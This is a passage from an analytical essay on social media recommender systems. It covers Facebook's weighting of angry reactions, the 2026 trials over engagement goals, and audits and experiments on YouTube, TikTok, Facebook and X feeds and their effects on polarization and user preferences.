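|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Under the 2017 weights, 300 angry reactions counted for more than 1,000 likes.

The Post's headline has misled some people about what Facebook chose. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out that the company gave all the new reactions the same weight, and argues that the effect on angry posts was unintended. The figures support Techdirt. In 2020 people clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times, so the extra weight gave far more points to "love" reactions than to "angry" ones.

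The ranking didn't cause all of people's anger, either. Pew Research Center studied 360,173 Facebook posts by members of Congress from February 2016 to July 2017. The most popular new reaction to these posts was "love" before the 2016 election and "angry" after it. The election is an obvious explanation for the shift, and the study ended before the 2018 change to the feed.

But even a rare reaction can do damage if it is concentrated on harmful posts. An employee had warned early on that favoring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible." In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. At first, then, the recommender was meeting its specified objective in a way that nobody had chosen, though an employee had foreseen the possibility.

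Users had no way of knowing how their clicks affected what they were shown. Zuckerberg once told a user who wanted to express dislike to use the angry face, which would have made Facebook show that person more of what they disliked. Clegg's comparison of the user to someone shopping for dinner doesn't work well here, because Facebook would have treated the user's attempt to reject something as a request for more of it.

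In April 2019 Facebook introduced a way to demote posts that drew disproportionately angry reactions, so for a time it had one rule that rewarded angry reactions and another that could penalize them. Its demotions often halved a post's score, which was enough to lower an average post with a score of a few hundred. But scores had no upper limit, and a few reached a billion. Such a post still had 500 million after being halved, so it stayed at the top. This was an ordinary arithmetic mistake, not something the system had learned.

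Later that year employees proposed giving more weight to "love" and "sad" reactions and less to the three that were common on toxic posts. At the last minute, managers stopped the plan from going worldwide. A staff member later explained that "the voice of caution won out by not trying to distinguish different reaction types." Others had pointed out that anger is a basic human emotion and may be essential to protests against corrupt governments.

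These objections are serious, and they explain why equal weights could look neutral, but the weights were neutral only between emotions. They favored strong reactions over mild ones, and in practice they helped the kinds of posts that provoked anger. Like the newspaper in Phillips-Brown's example, Facebook could not be neutral in every respect, and leaving the weights alone was also a judgment about what to favor.

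In September 2020 Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. According to Merrill and Oremus, its data scientists found that users then got less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active. This is better evidence than the earlier correlations because it comes from a change to the ranking, though Facebook made other changes around the same time, such as raising the weight of a "love" reaction to that of two likes and ignoring one-character comments.

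A Facebook spokesperson, Dani Lever, told the Post that the company was still studying which content creates negative experiences so that it could show less of that content. Nieman Lab (2021), summarizing the investigation, describes managers' record in responding to employees' concerns as mixed, which seems fair, since managers rejected some proposals and eventually adopted others.

### Engagement goals in court

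The Facebook documents from 2021 mostly concern what people see. Lawyers in the 2026 trials asked how long the companies wanted people, especially children, to stay on their platforms. The main case, in Los Angeles, concerned a 20-year-old woman who said that Instagram and YouTube had harmed her as a child. The jury found both companies negligent, and both have appealed (Fortune, 2026).

One exhibit was an email in which Zuckerberg aimed to raise time spent by 12% over three years. Good Morning America (2026) dates the email to 2016 and reports that he acknowledged the company had once set such goals but said "we changed that." Another document recorded a goal of increasing the time that 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, which requires users to be at least 13. According to WYSU (2026), Zuckerberg said he did not remember the context of an email more than ten years old.

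More recent documents set "milestones" for daily use of Instagram to rise from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026. Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg denied these were attempts to maximize scrolling and called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable. He distinguished between expecting people to use a valuable product more and telling a team to make them use it more. The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, asked whether people might also do something more because they were addicted. Zuckerberg said this "can be true" but didn't apply here.

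His distinction is real because a company can forecast an increase without rewarding anyone for it. But like the platform in Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model, the company can't tell just from the minutes users spend whether the forecast came true for a good reason.

Goodrow defended YouTube in similar terms. Shown documents that made engagement a priority, he testified that YouTube "is not designed to maximise time" but to give people the most value, as The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026) reports. He said endless scrolling would be a sign that the recommendations had failed, and pointed to the site's timers and reminders to take breaks. This may accurately describe the objective YouTube intended, but as an account of the objective it specified, it is hard to reconcile with the billion-hour goal and a ranking model that estimates watch time.

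Some exhibits were more colorful than informative. According to Fortune (2026), Lanier quoted Google documents that compared some of the company's products to a casino, and a Meta employee who had said Instagram was "like a drug." The Tech Oversight Project's *YouTube Addiction Inc* (2026) highlights the phrase "Goal is not viewership, it's viewer addiction" from the YouTube exhibits. That remark proves little unless we know whether its author was setting a target or criticizing one.

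Eric Goldman, a law professor quoted in *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg Faces Jury in High-Stakes Civil Trial in Los Angeles* (Bansal, 2026), said that nobody disputed that Meta sought engagement, only whether it had intentionally addicted users and harmed them in ways the law recognizes. So longer visits were generally an outcome Meta chose. People also designed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which four states challenged in a later trial, according to *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates* (Sataua, 2026). Lost sleep or worse mental health could still be an unwanted side effect of those choices.

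### When leaving it alone became a choice

Probably nobody at Facebook chose to promote outrage in 2018. Zuckerberg publicly expected the change to reduce the time people spent on the site, and love and anger reactions had the same weight. James Barnes, a former employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that the company had hoped to bring people closer together, but didn't understand how the change might backfire because the platform had become so complex. In his 2021 essay, Clegg complains about critics who think social media companies do their damage intentionally, and the documents mostly support him about the launch.

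They are less helpful to him from 2019 on, because by then the company's own researchers had linked the ranking to angrier posts, and employees had proposed specific changes. Zuckerberg's answer to Stepanov in April 2020 was a choice in the ordinary sense. He knew the proposal's purpose and possible drawbacks, and he gave priority to engagement. In doing so he accepted a risk of more falsehood and division, though this doesn't mean he wanted people to be angry.

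In the managers' defense, they didn't know that cutting the weight of the angry reaction would leave activity unchanged. But Facebook routinely tested changes on some of its users, so it could have found out sooner. It first demoted angry posts in April 2019 and decided to stop rewarding angry reactions about seventeen months later.

Defenders of neutrality can point to the people in this episode who made decisions on known dates. But the episode counts against their advice to act on people and leave the technology alone. After engineers changed a few numbers in September 2020, Facebook's data scientists found less misinformation in the feed, even though the company had the same chief executive and the same users as before.

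## What audits of filter bubbles and radicalization found

Researchers outside the companies audit recommenders by recording what the systems show to real or simulated users. They usually can't change the ranking and measure what happens to the feed, as Facebook's data scientists could. Most audits of political content test one of two claims.

The activist Eli Pariser made the older claim in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. He argued that when software chooses items based on what each person has liked before, people gradually stop seeing anything that doesn't suit them and can't know what they are missing. The content needn't be extreme, so someone whose feed had shrunk to only cake recipes would be in a filter bubble.

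The newer claim is that YouTube leads people down a "rabbit hole." The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made it in a 2018 New York Times article, and Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google employee, later supported it. As Lewis (2020) summarizes the theory in *All YouTube, Not Just the Algorithm, is a Far-Right Propaganda Machine*, YouTube nudges people toward more and more extreme content to keep them on the site, which may be harmless for most subjects but in politics can end in conspiracy theories or white supremacist propaganda. If this is right, YouTube is a real case of what Stuart Russell describes.

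A filter bubble keeps showing people content that fits their existing views, while a rabbit hole leads them to something new, so evidence for one can be evidence against the other. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a rabbit hole. Megan Brown, who studied real YouTube users at New York University, told the journalist Angwin that her team counted only content beyond a threshold based on the 5th and 95th percentiles of an ideological scale. The NESS (2026), a science blog, describes a study that counts any widening circle of related content, such as going from one video about bread to dozens about ovens, even if the views in it don't become more extreme.

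### Four designs and what they miss

| Design | What researchers record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl without a history | Recommendations for a visitor the platform knows nothing about | Personalization, and what people click on |
| Sock puppets | What automated accounts see after watching videos the researchers chose | Whether any real person behaves like that |
| Panel of real users | What volunteers watch | Usually, the recommendations they ignored |
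| Counterfactual bots | What a bot sees if it copies a real user's history and then obeys the recommender | What the user would have watched with no recommender at all |

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, explain why ordinary sock puppets can't show whether the recommender or the user is responsible for partisan viewing. A bot that follows every recommendation may end up on partisan videos, but an otherwise identical user who ignored the recommendations might have watched videos that were just as partisan. To attribute the result to the recommender, a researcher has to show that following it leads to more partisan videos than not following it.

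### Recommendations without a history

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues carried out what they believed was the first large audit of radicalization on the site. They collected 72 million comments on 330,925 videos from 349 channels, and sorted 281 of the channels into three groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consists of academics and podcast hosts who discuss controversial subjects such as race and IQ. The "Alt-lite" flirts with white supremacist ideas but denies holding them, and the "Alt-right" promotes them openly. The other 68 channels, from media outlets such as Vox and The Guardian, served as a comparison.

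To test whether YouTube has a pipeline to the far right, the researchers tracked people who in 2017 had commented only on the two milder groups of channels. Of those they could still find the following year, about 12% had commented on an Alt-right video, compared with at most around 5% of those who had started on media channels. Roughly 40% of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had once commented only on the milder groups.

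Comments are an indirect measure of belief, though the researchers checked 900 of them and found only five that criticized the video. More importantly, they tracked people moving toward the Alt-right but not away from it, so the figures don't give the net movement. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the figures are also little help in explaining why people moved.

To find out whether recommendations were responsible, the researchers collected more than two million between May and July 2019, without logging in. They then simulated a visitor who clicks on five random recommendations in a row. Starting from an Alt-lite channel, the visitor came across an Alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts when following the related channels listed on YouTube channel pages, but only about once in 2,000 when following recommended videos. Even that figure leaves out recommendations leading outside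 the sample, which made up more than three-quarters of the total.

In *Algorithmic Extremism*, Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. With a volunteer's help, they labeled 816 political channels, and they collected the recommendations YouTube showed an anonymous visitor each day. They used these to estimate how often YouTube recommended each category of channel to viewers of every other category. White nationalist and conspiracy channels received almost no recommendations. YouTube recommended partisan right-wing channels, a category that includes Fox News, to viewers of conspiracy channels 5.5 million more times than the reverse. Ledwich and Zaitsev found partial support for the idea that YouTube recommends more of the same, since 51% of recommendations from mainstream center-left channels stayed within that category. But they concluded that the algorithm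 "actively discourages" people from visiting extremist content.

Critics objected that an anonymous visitor has no history for the recommender to work with. According to Quartz, Arvind Narayanan argued that this made the whole design flawed, and Tufekci mocked the idea of studying recommendations without logging in. But McCann, in *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"*, rewrote the paper's abstract to claim only that YouTube doesn't promote radical videos to people new to the site, and called that a valuable finding. Ledwich and Zaitsev had written that they didn't expect logged-in users to get drastically different recommendations, but they also reported noticing that recommendations became more finely tuned with each video watched.

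Ledwich replied, according to Columbia Journalism Review, that much of the research supporting the radicalization theory also lacked personalized data. This is true of Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' crawl. The two crawls also largely agree about recommended videos, which hardly ever led a new visitor to white supremacists. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' more alarming results come mainly from the comments, and commenters may have found a channel through a friend, a search or a link on another site rather than a recommendation.

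### What real users watched

Panel studies avoid the problem of the missing history by following real people. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020) used the browsing records of 309,813 people in the US from January 2016 to December 2019. News of any kind made up 11% of what they watched on YouTube, and most of it came from mainstream sources. The number of people watching far-right videos fell slightly over the four years, while the total time spent on them rose slightly. "Anti-woke" videos gained viewers and watch time. When people watched several videos in a row, the later ones were on average no more extreme than the earlier ones.

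This is some of the best evidence against the rabbit-hole theory, because three of the four years came before YouTube's 2019 change, and the theory should have held then if it ever did. If the recommender had pulled most viewers a little further with every video, the effect should appear in the records. But an average over so many people can hide a small group who were pulled in, and the records don't include the recommendations that people ignored.

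In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube videos* (2022), Chen and colleagues analyzed 2020 data on what people watched and what YouTube recommended to them. They defined rabbit holes precisely because earlier fears about how often people fell into them had rested on anecdotes. They concluded that people who already felt racial or gender resentment were mostly seeking out the alternative and extremist videos they watched. Of the 1,181 people studied, 6% watched extremist videos, and most of those had deliberately subscribed to extremist channels, according to Thought Shrapnel's *An end to rabbit hole radicalization?* (2023). Thought Shrapnel also notes that the data can't show how those people behaved before 2019. Someone who subscribed in 2020 may have discovered the channel through a recommendation in 2017.

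### Bots that do as they are told

Sock puppets have produced more worrying results than panels. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* compared how YouTube, Reddit and Gab, a site popular with the far right, responded to accounts with a viewing history supplied by researchers. Only YouTube promoted extreme content. Haroon and colleagues (2023), whose work is summarized in *New Study Suggests Right-Wing Bias in YouTube Recommendation Algorithm* (Iyer, 2023), asked whether YouTube's recommendations match a user's politics and become more extreme as the user follows them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues, who review this kind of audit, accept that blindly following the recommender leads to ideologically biased recommendations, but say that no study has supported the most alarming early accounts. They also object that some bots watch far more extreme content than any real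 user does.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues had their own bots copy real people's viewing histories. They took 125 histories of 120 videos each from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose browsing they could follow from October 2021 to December 2022. Thirty-two belonged to people who watched almost exclusively centrist news, and 93 to people who watched far-right news in varying amounts. They deliberately included so many far-right viewers because such histories made up only about 1% of those they had sampled.

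For each history, four bots watched the first 60 videos in the same order, so YouTube had the same evidence about all of them. One bot then went on to watch the real user's next 60 videos. Another clicked on whatever was at the top of the sidebar, a third picked at random from the sidebar, and the last picked at random from the home page. The researchers scored each video by how partisan its channel was and calculated

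preference = partisanship of the user's videos − partisanship of the obedient bot's videos

On average, all three obedient bots ended up with less partisan videos than the user, the opposite of what would happen if the recommender were pulling people toward the extremes. The difference was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right news the user watched. The home page was the most moderate source of recommendations, and the obedient bots' videos did not become more extreme over time.

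In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations practically disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos. They lasted longer on the home page, especially for bots that had watched 120 far-right videos instead of 30.

Calling the difference "preference" goes a bit too far, however. The real users also saw YouTube's recommendations and could click on the most partisan one in every list, so the experiment compares choosing among recommendations with simply following them. It doesn't show what anyone would have watched on a site without them. And if a feed had changed someone's tastes years earlier, as Russell fears, this method would count the new tastes as the person's own. The researchers also classified people by all 120 videos, including the 60 used in the comparison, which probably makes the gap for the heaviest viewers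 look larger than it is. The result is still strong evidence against the simplest version of the rabbit hole, in which a person only has to keep clicking on what comes next.

### How different audits can both be right

Some of the disagreement is about dates. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected their recommendations a few months after YouTube announced its 2019 change, and they note that nobody outside the company can recover YouTube's past recommendations. The counterfactual bots came later still. If an audit finds little radicalization in 2022, YouTube may have had a serious problem in 2016 and fixed it, or it may never have had one.

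Much of the remaining difference between the findings comes from averaging over different groups of people. In a study of real users published by the ADL, an American organization that fights antisemitism, 29.3% of the recommendations shown beside videos from extremist channels were for other such videos, but only 2.1% of all participants ever followed a recommendation to an extremist channel.

A hypothetical example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 1,000 people each see 1,000 recommendations. Twenty of them see half of theirs while watching extremist videos, and 30% of those recommendations are for other extremist videos. Nobody sees extremist recommendations anywhere else. Together, the twenty people get 20 × 500 × 0.3 = 3,000 extremist recommendations, out of a million for everybody. A researcher who starts from extremist videos will report 30%, and one who averages over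 all users will report 0.3%. Both figures are correct, but the first is more useful to someone worried about a nephew who already watches these channels, and the second to someone who wants to know whether YouTube is radicalizing the country.

The audits found more evidence of a mild filter bubble for people who already watch extremist videos than of a rabbit hole for everyone else. But even a small percentage of users is a lot of people on a site with more than two billion, and the audits can't rule out that recommendations made some of them more extreme.

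### Supply and demand

In *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful*, the political scientist Kevin Munger explains how far-right videos could have gained an audience that the recommender didn't create, an argument he developed with Joseph Phillips. YouTube let almost anyone produce political video, and many people wanted it, partly because they could listen while driving a truck or working in a warehouse. From about 2013 to 2017, by his account, people looking for politics in the style of internet culture could find plenty from the far right but hardly anything from the left. Almost any system that matched these viewers with videos they might like would therefore have sent them to the far right.

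Munger tests this on the story of Caleb, a young man whose radicalization the New York Times described in a podcast. YouTube's algorithm recommended a far-right YouTuber to Caleb, who went on to watch many of his videos. Munger asks how different the algorithm would have had to be to prevent his radicalization. The YouTuber was popular, so Caleb might well have come across him anyway. Munger thinks the result would have been much the same if YouTube had played one video after another, as a cable news channel does, or if Caleb had watched the YouTuber's videos in order of popularity. Left-wing YouTubers who understood the same culture eventually changed Caleb's mind.

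Munger also thinks critics help YouTube by treating its algorithm as all-powerful. Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, was keen to stress how scientific the algorithm was. Munger makes the same complaint about critics of Facebook who accept the company's claims about how well its targeted ads work.

This explanation fits the panels well, and it would suit Nick Clegg, since it traces what people watch to what they and the video makers want. But Munger admits that creators help shape demand and that the algorithm accelerates some trends. Supply also depends on the recommender, because people make more of whatever the platform rewards, as some political parties told Facebook they were doing after its 2018 change. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies* (2026) attributes extremism both to what people watch and to what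 platforms give creators an incentive to make.

Most audits can't detect an effect of that kind because they only measure which existing videos the recommender picks. If watch time encouraged thousands of people to make long conspiracy videos, a bot could later find those videos in its feed, but that wouldn't show why people had made them. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, YouTube may recommend fewer fringe videos to people who aren't looking for them since the 2019 change, but it remains a major site for extremism and conspiracy theories.

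### TikTok's leanings

Munger thought TikTok might be different, because its algorithm is much more central to the app and the feedback between creators and viewers is much faster. Recent audits have found that its feed responds quickly to users but doesn't always give them more of what they watched.

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 sock puppet accounts, most of them in September 2025. Each account started by searching for videos on a controversial topic and watching 25 that took one side. For the next 15 days it spent up to an hour a day on the main feed, where the researchers used a language model to choose its response to each video. The account watched, liked and bookmarked videos that took the same side, and skipped nearly everything else. It also watched any cooking videos that came up, as a neutral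 comparison.

When the researchers gave accounts an interest in both cooking and a controversial topic from the start, cooking took over the feed. The table shows the results for accounts that started with only the controversial topic.

| Topic | Videos on the topic shown to eight accounts in 15 days |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

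Politics quickly filled 60–80% of the feed, while the other topics gave way to cooking. TikTok showed accounts that had started on vaccine misinformation an average of two videos about vaccines in the whole period. Although these accounts had left a clear record of what they liked, TikTok mostly showed them recipes, which does not fit the idea of a rabbit hole.

Pecher and colleagues suspect that TikTok suppresses topics that attract misinformation, because the feed treated vaccines very differently from politics even though vaccine hashtags are also popular. They may be right, but the accounts' behavior could also have contributed. An account that opposed vaccines skipped videos that defended them, and TikTok may have taken this as a lack of interest in vaccines altogether.

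Accounts that watched political videos from one side and skipped those from the other mostly got videos from the side they watched, with no drift over time. This is a kind of filter bubble, though the skipping made it easy to produce. In January 2026 the researchers ran four more accounts that watched both sides equally. These accounts got mostly left-leaning political videos, and the imbalance grew. On a scale from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning), the balance moved from about −0.7 to −0.8, so the left-leaning share rose from roughly 85% to 90%.

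Earlier audits had found the opposite. According to Yan and Wu's *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) reported a slant toward Republican content on TikTok during the 2024 presidential election. As Pecher and colleagues describe that work, even accounts that had started with left-leaning videos got right-leaning ones, mainly because of videos attacking the other party. TikTok may have changed its algorithm between the audits, but the news and the party in power had also changed, and the party in power gives people something to attack. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the US at the time may explain their result.

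Neither audit is enough to conclude that TikTok favors a party. The Insider reports that 78% of TikTok's political recommendations in Germany featured content linked to the far-right party AfD. Munger's point about supply applies here too, because we can't tell whether the feed favored the AfD without knowing how much of the political video on German TikTok concerned it.

Results also depend on the details of an audit's method. In a pilot, Yan and Wu found that just watching many partisan videos didn't give their accounts a recognizable political leaning, so they had the accounts search for partisan channels first. In 2025, Matej Mosnar, one of Pecher's co-authors, led an attempt to repeat earlier TikTok audits and found them hard to reproduce. A single TikTok audit is therefore best read as a description of the feed it studied during the period of the audit.

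Yan and Wu's main study compared the comments that nine left-leaning accounts, eight right-leaning accounts and five new accounts saw under 65 politically neutral TikTok videos about the 2024 election. The top comments were nearly the same for every account, but their order differed considerably on about a quarter of the videos. So TikTok wasn't hiding the other side's comments, though people who read only the first two or three might have missed them.

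### Telling the feed to stop

Clegg's picture of users as shoppers assumes that they can refuse things. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested this on TikTok with cooking, fitness and sports betting. They had accounts watch every video on one topic, then made copies of each account with the same viewing history to compare ways of rejecting the topic. Some copies skipped its videos. Others watched them and then pressed "Not Interested," which users can reach only through the share menu or by holding a finger on the video.

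Skipping videos and pressing the button both reduced how often a topic appeared. In an initial test with cooking, the topic made up 30.5% of videos for accounts that kept watching, 16% for accounts that skipped, and under 5% for accounts that pressed the button, about what a new user would see. In the larger experiment, the button worked better than skipping in 10 of 15 runs, with no clear difference between the two in the rest.

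Then some of the accounts started watching the topic again. The researchers counted a relapse if one of these accounts got significantly more of the topic than a copy that kept rejecting it.

| | Cooking | Fitness | Sports betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos on the topic, out of 200, for an account that watched them | 89 | 76 | 89 |
| The same for a new account that skipped everything | 17 | 3 | 3 |
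| Relapses after skipping | 5 of 5 runs | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Relapses after "Not Interested" | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

TikTok can arguably be defended for recommending cooking videos to an account that has started watching them again, since the user presumably wants them. The same behavior is more worrying with sports betting. Someone trying to give up gambling may press the button 50 times and then watch a few betting videos in a weak moment. In one run out of five, the feed then went back to offering more of them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan would say that the person's impulses had overridden their more patient preferences.

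The experiment supports Clegg in that the controls have some effect. Kaplan and colleagues are careful to say that it doesn't show that the controls satisfy people. Real users have complained that the button doesn't work, and a statistically clear reduction may still leave them with more of the content than they want.

### From exposure to objectives

An audit can show that a feed gives people something they didn't ask for. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) audited YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, where many parents fear that it encourages their children to speak Russian instead of Kyrgyz. The researchers used sock puppets to collect recommendations and search results, and assistants at a university in the capital, Bishkek, labeled the languages in 10,741 videos. An account that had watched a series of Kyrgyz cartoons was likely to get fewer recommendations in Kyrgyz than a brand-new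 account. Results were similar in Bishkek and in a village where people rarely speak Russian. Parents could reduce the amount of Russian by sharing a device with their children instead of giving them their own phones.

Clegg's mirror doesn't explain this, because the account's choices pointed the other way. Presumably nobody at YouTube chose it either. Perhaps the cartoons marked the viewer as a child, and children in the region had mostly watched Russian videos. Or perhaps Russian videos hold people's attention for longer. We can't tell which from the audit, because it records what the recommender shows, not the quantity the recommender maximizes.

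Different objectives can lead to the same feed. Once the invented user has acquired a taste for sensational items, a one-step optimizer and a long-range planner will both show sensational items, and an auditor who arrives at that point can't tell the two systems apart. The difference was visible only earlier, and only to an auditor who knew which items the system predicted would get more clicks.

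The moderate recommendations that Hosseinmardi and colleagues found on YouTube also have two possible explanations. The company may have changed what it maximizes and stopped rewarding long conspiracy videos, or it may have kept maximizing much the same thing while holding back a list of videos. Outsiders would need YouTube's formula or internal documents to tell which.

Audits reveal even less about what people at a company intended. An audit of Facebook in 2018 could have found many angry posts near the top of the feed, but it could not have shown whether the company had singled out anger for extra weight.

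## Whether ranked feeds change opinions, and whether users want what they get

Researchers also can't learn from audits whether a feed changes anyone's mind or whether users would rather have seen something else. They have to survey users, or change the feeds of some randomly chosen users and compare those users with others whose feeds stayed the same. Several of these studies compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a person follows.

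### Political tweets that people would rather not see

When Clegg treats scrolling as a sign of approval, he relies on what economists call revealed preferences, which we infer from what people do. Stated preferences are what people report when asked. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the two on Twitter in February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company.

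A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 American users, and covered the screen so that the users couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. They then showed each user both sets in random order and asked about every tweet, including whether the user wanted to see more like it.

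The table shows the differences between the ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers typically vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 means the average ranked tweet was angrier than about 68% of the chronological tweets.

| What participants judged | Difference in the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
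| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Clegg is right about the feed as a whole, but people only slightly preferred the ranked tweets. They preferred the political tweets they would have seen in chronological order to the ones the ranking picked. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. They stayed for things they said they didn't want, like the guest with the bowl of chips in Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's paper.

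The chronological tweets all came from accounts that people had decided to follow, so their choice of accounts can't fully explain the extra anger. But Milli and colleagues point out that people often follow accounts they first saw in a ranked feed, so the comparison is imperfect because the ranking also shapes the chronological feed over the years.

### Ranking by what people say they want

One remedy is to rank tweets by what people say they want instead of what they click. Milli and colleagues tried this with the roughly twenty tweets each person had judged. They scored a tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets.

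The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, and its tweets had made readers happier. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It also had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Readers did not feel significantly different about the two sides after reading these tweets than after reading Twitter's.

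When people could say what they wanted, many wanted to hear less from their opponents. This partly supports Kathleen Stock's doubts about considered preferences. A company that switched from clicks to surveys would have a better proxy for what its users want, but its feed might become more one-sided.

The result surprised researchers a little because a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues had suggested the opposite. In that study, ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. Milli and colleagues suggest that favoring one's own political side may be partly deliberate, since people may be willing to keep a political bias even if they would correct a racial one they noticed.

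A small change to the method seemed to avoid the trade-off. Tweets could receive only three possible scores, so many tied, and the researchers had been breaking ties at random. When they instead favored tweets without hostility toward political opponents, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided. However, someone has to decide to use hostility as the tiebreaker, and the users hadn't asked for that.

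These results come from a pool of about twenty tweets per person, and Twitter's ranking had already selected roughly half of them. Twitter could choose from a much larger pool, which might include polite tweets from the other side that people would be glad to read. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Switching Facebook's algorithm off

The best-known experiment on opinions took place during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give randomly chosen volunteers chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram from September 24 to December 23 (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023).

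*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that volunteers given a chronological Facebook feed saw almost half less uncivil content than people with the ranked feed, but over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources. Volunteers with chronological feeds also spent much less time on both Facebook and Instagram. But they did not become significantly more or less polarized in their positions on issues or their feelings about the two parties. They knew as much about the election as people with ranked feeds and were as likely to vote.

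One of two companion experiments on Facebook removed every reshared post from people's feeds, and the other cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Neither had a measurable effect on polarization.

The researchers cautioned that three months may be too short to undo a slow effect. They also noted that the volunteers' friends still had ranked feeds, so the ranking could influence what those friends saw and passed on. Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed to monitor its independence, considered the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited that independence.

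The comparison group's ranked feed changed in the middle of the experiment by Guess and colleagues. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during the period when the changes may have been in force.

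A simple calculation shows why this matters. Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 such items for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency measures reduced the ranked figure by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them (59/0.76). The ranked feed would then have had 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, rather than 41% less. This is only a rough estimate, because the two teams measured untrustworthiness differently, their study periods don't match exactly, and the calculation assumes that the measures did not affect the chronological feed.

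The criticism means that the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually careful version of Facebook's ranking. It mainly concerns what people saw, and doesn't show that Facebook's usual ranking changes opinions. The episode also shows that Meta could reduce the spread of untrustworthy news when it wanted to. The company later withdrew the measures, and according to Bagchi and colleagues, some employees have said it did so for the sake of growth.

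### Switching X's algorithm on

Guess and colleagues took a ranked feed away from people who had been using one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of both stopping and starting to use one. They didn't need the company's help because X (formerly Twitter) let its users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. Before the experiment, 76% of the participants used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one.

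In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of those who began, 4,965 completed the final survey. Some had been assigned the feed they already used, and they served as the comparison group for people who switched away from that feed. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

| | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
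|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thinks the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | −7.4 | +0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the ranked feed on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. Sample size doesn't explain the difference, because about 3,760 people had started on the ranked feed and only about 1,200 on the chronological one, which gave the researchers a better chance of detecting an effect of switching off.

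Switching the ranked feed on changed some people's opinions about the news, but the effects were also limited. Priorities on the issues in the first row, which include inflation, immigration and crime, changed from about 38% to 42%. Neither switching the ranked feed on nor switching it off had a detectable effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly they feel toward their own political side and toward the other. The effects seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure.

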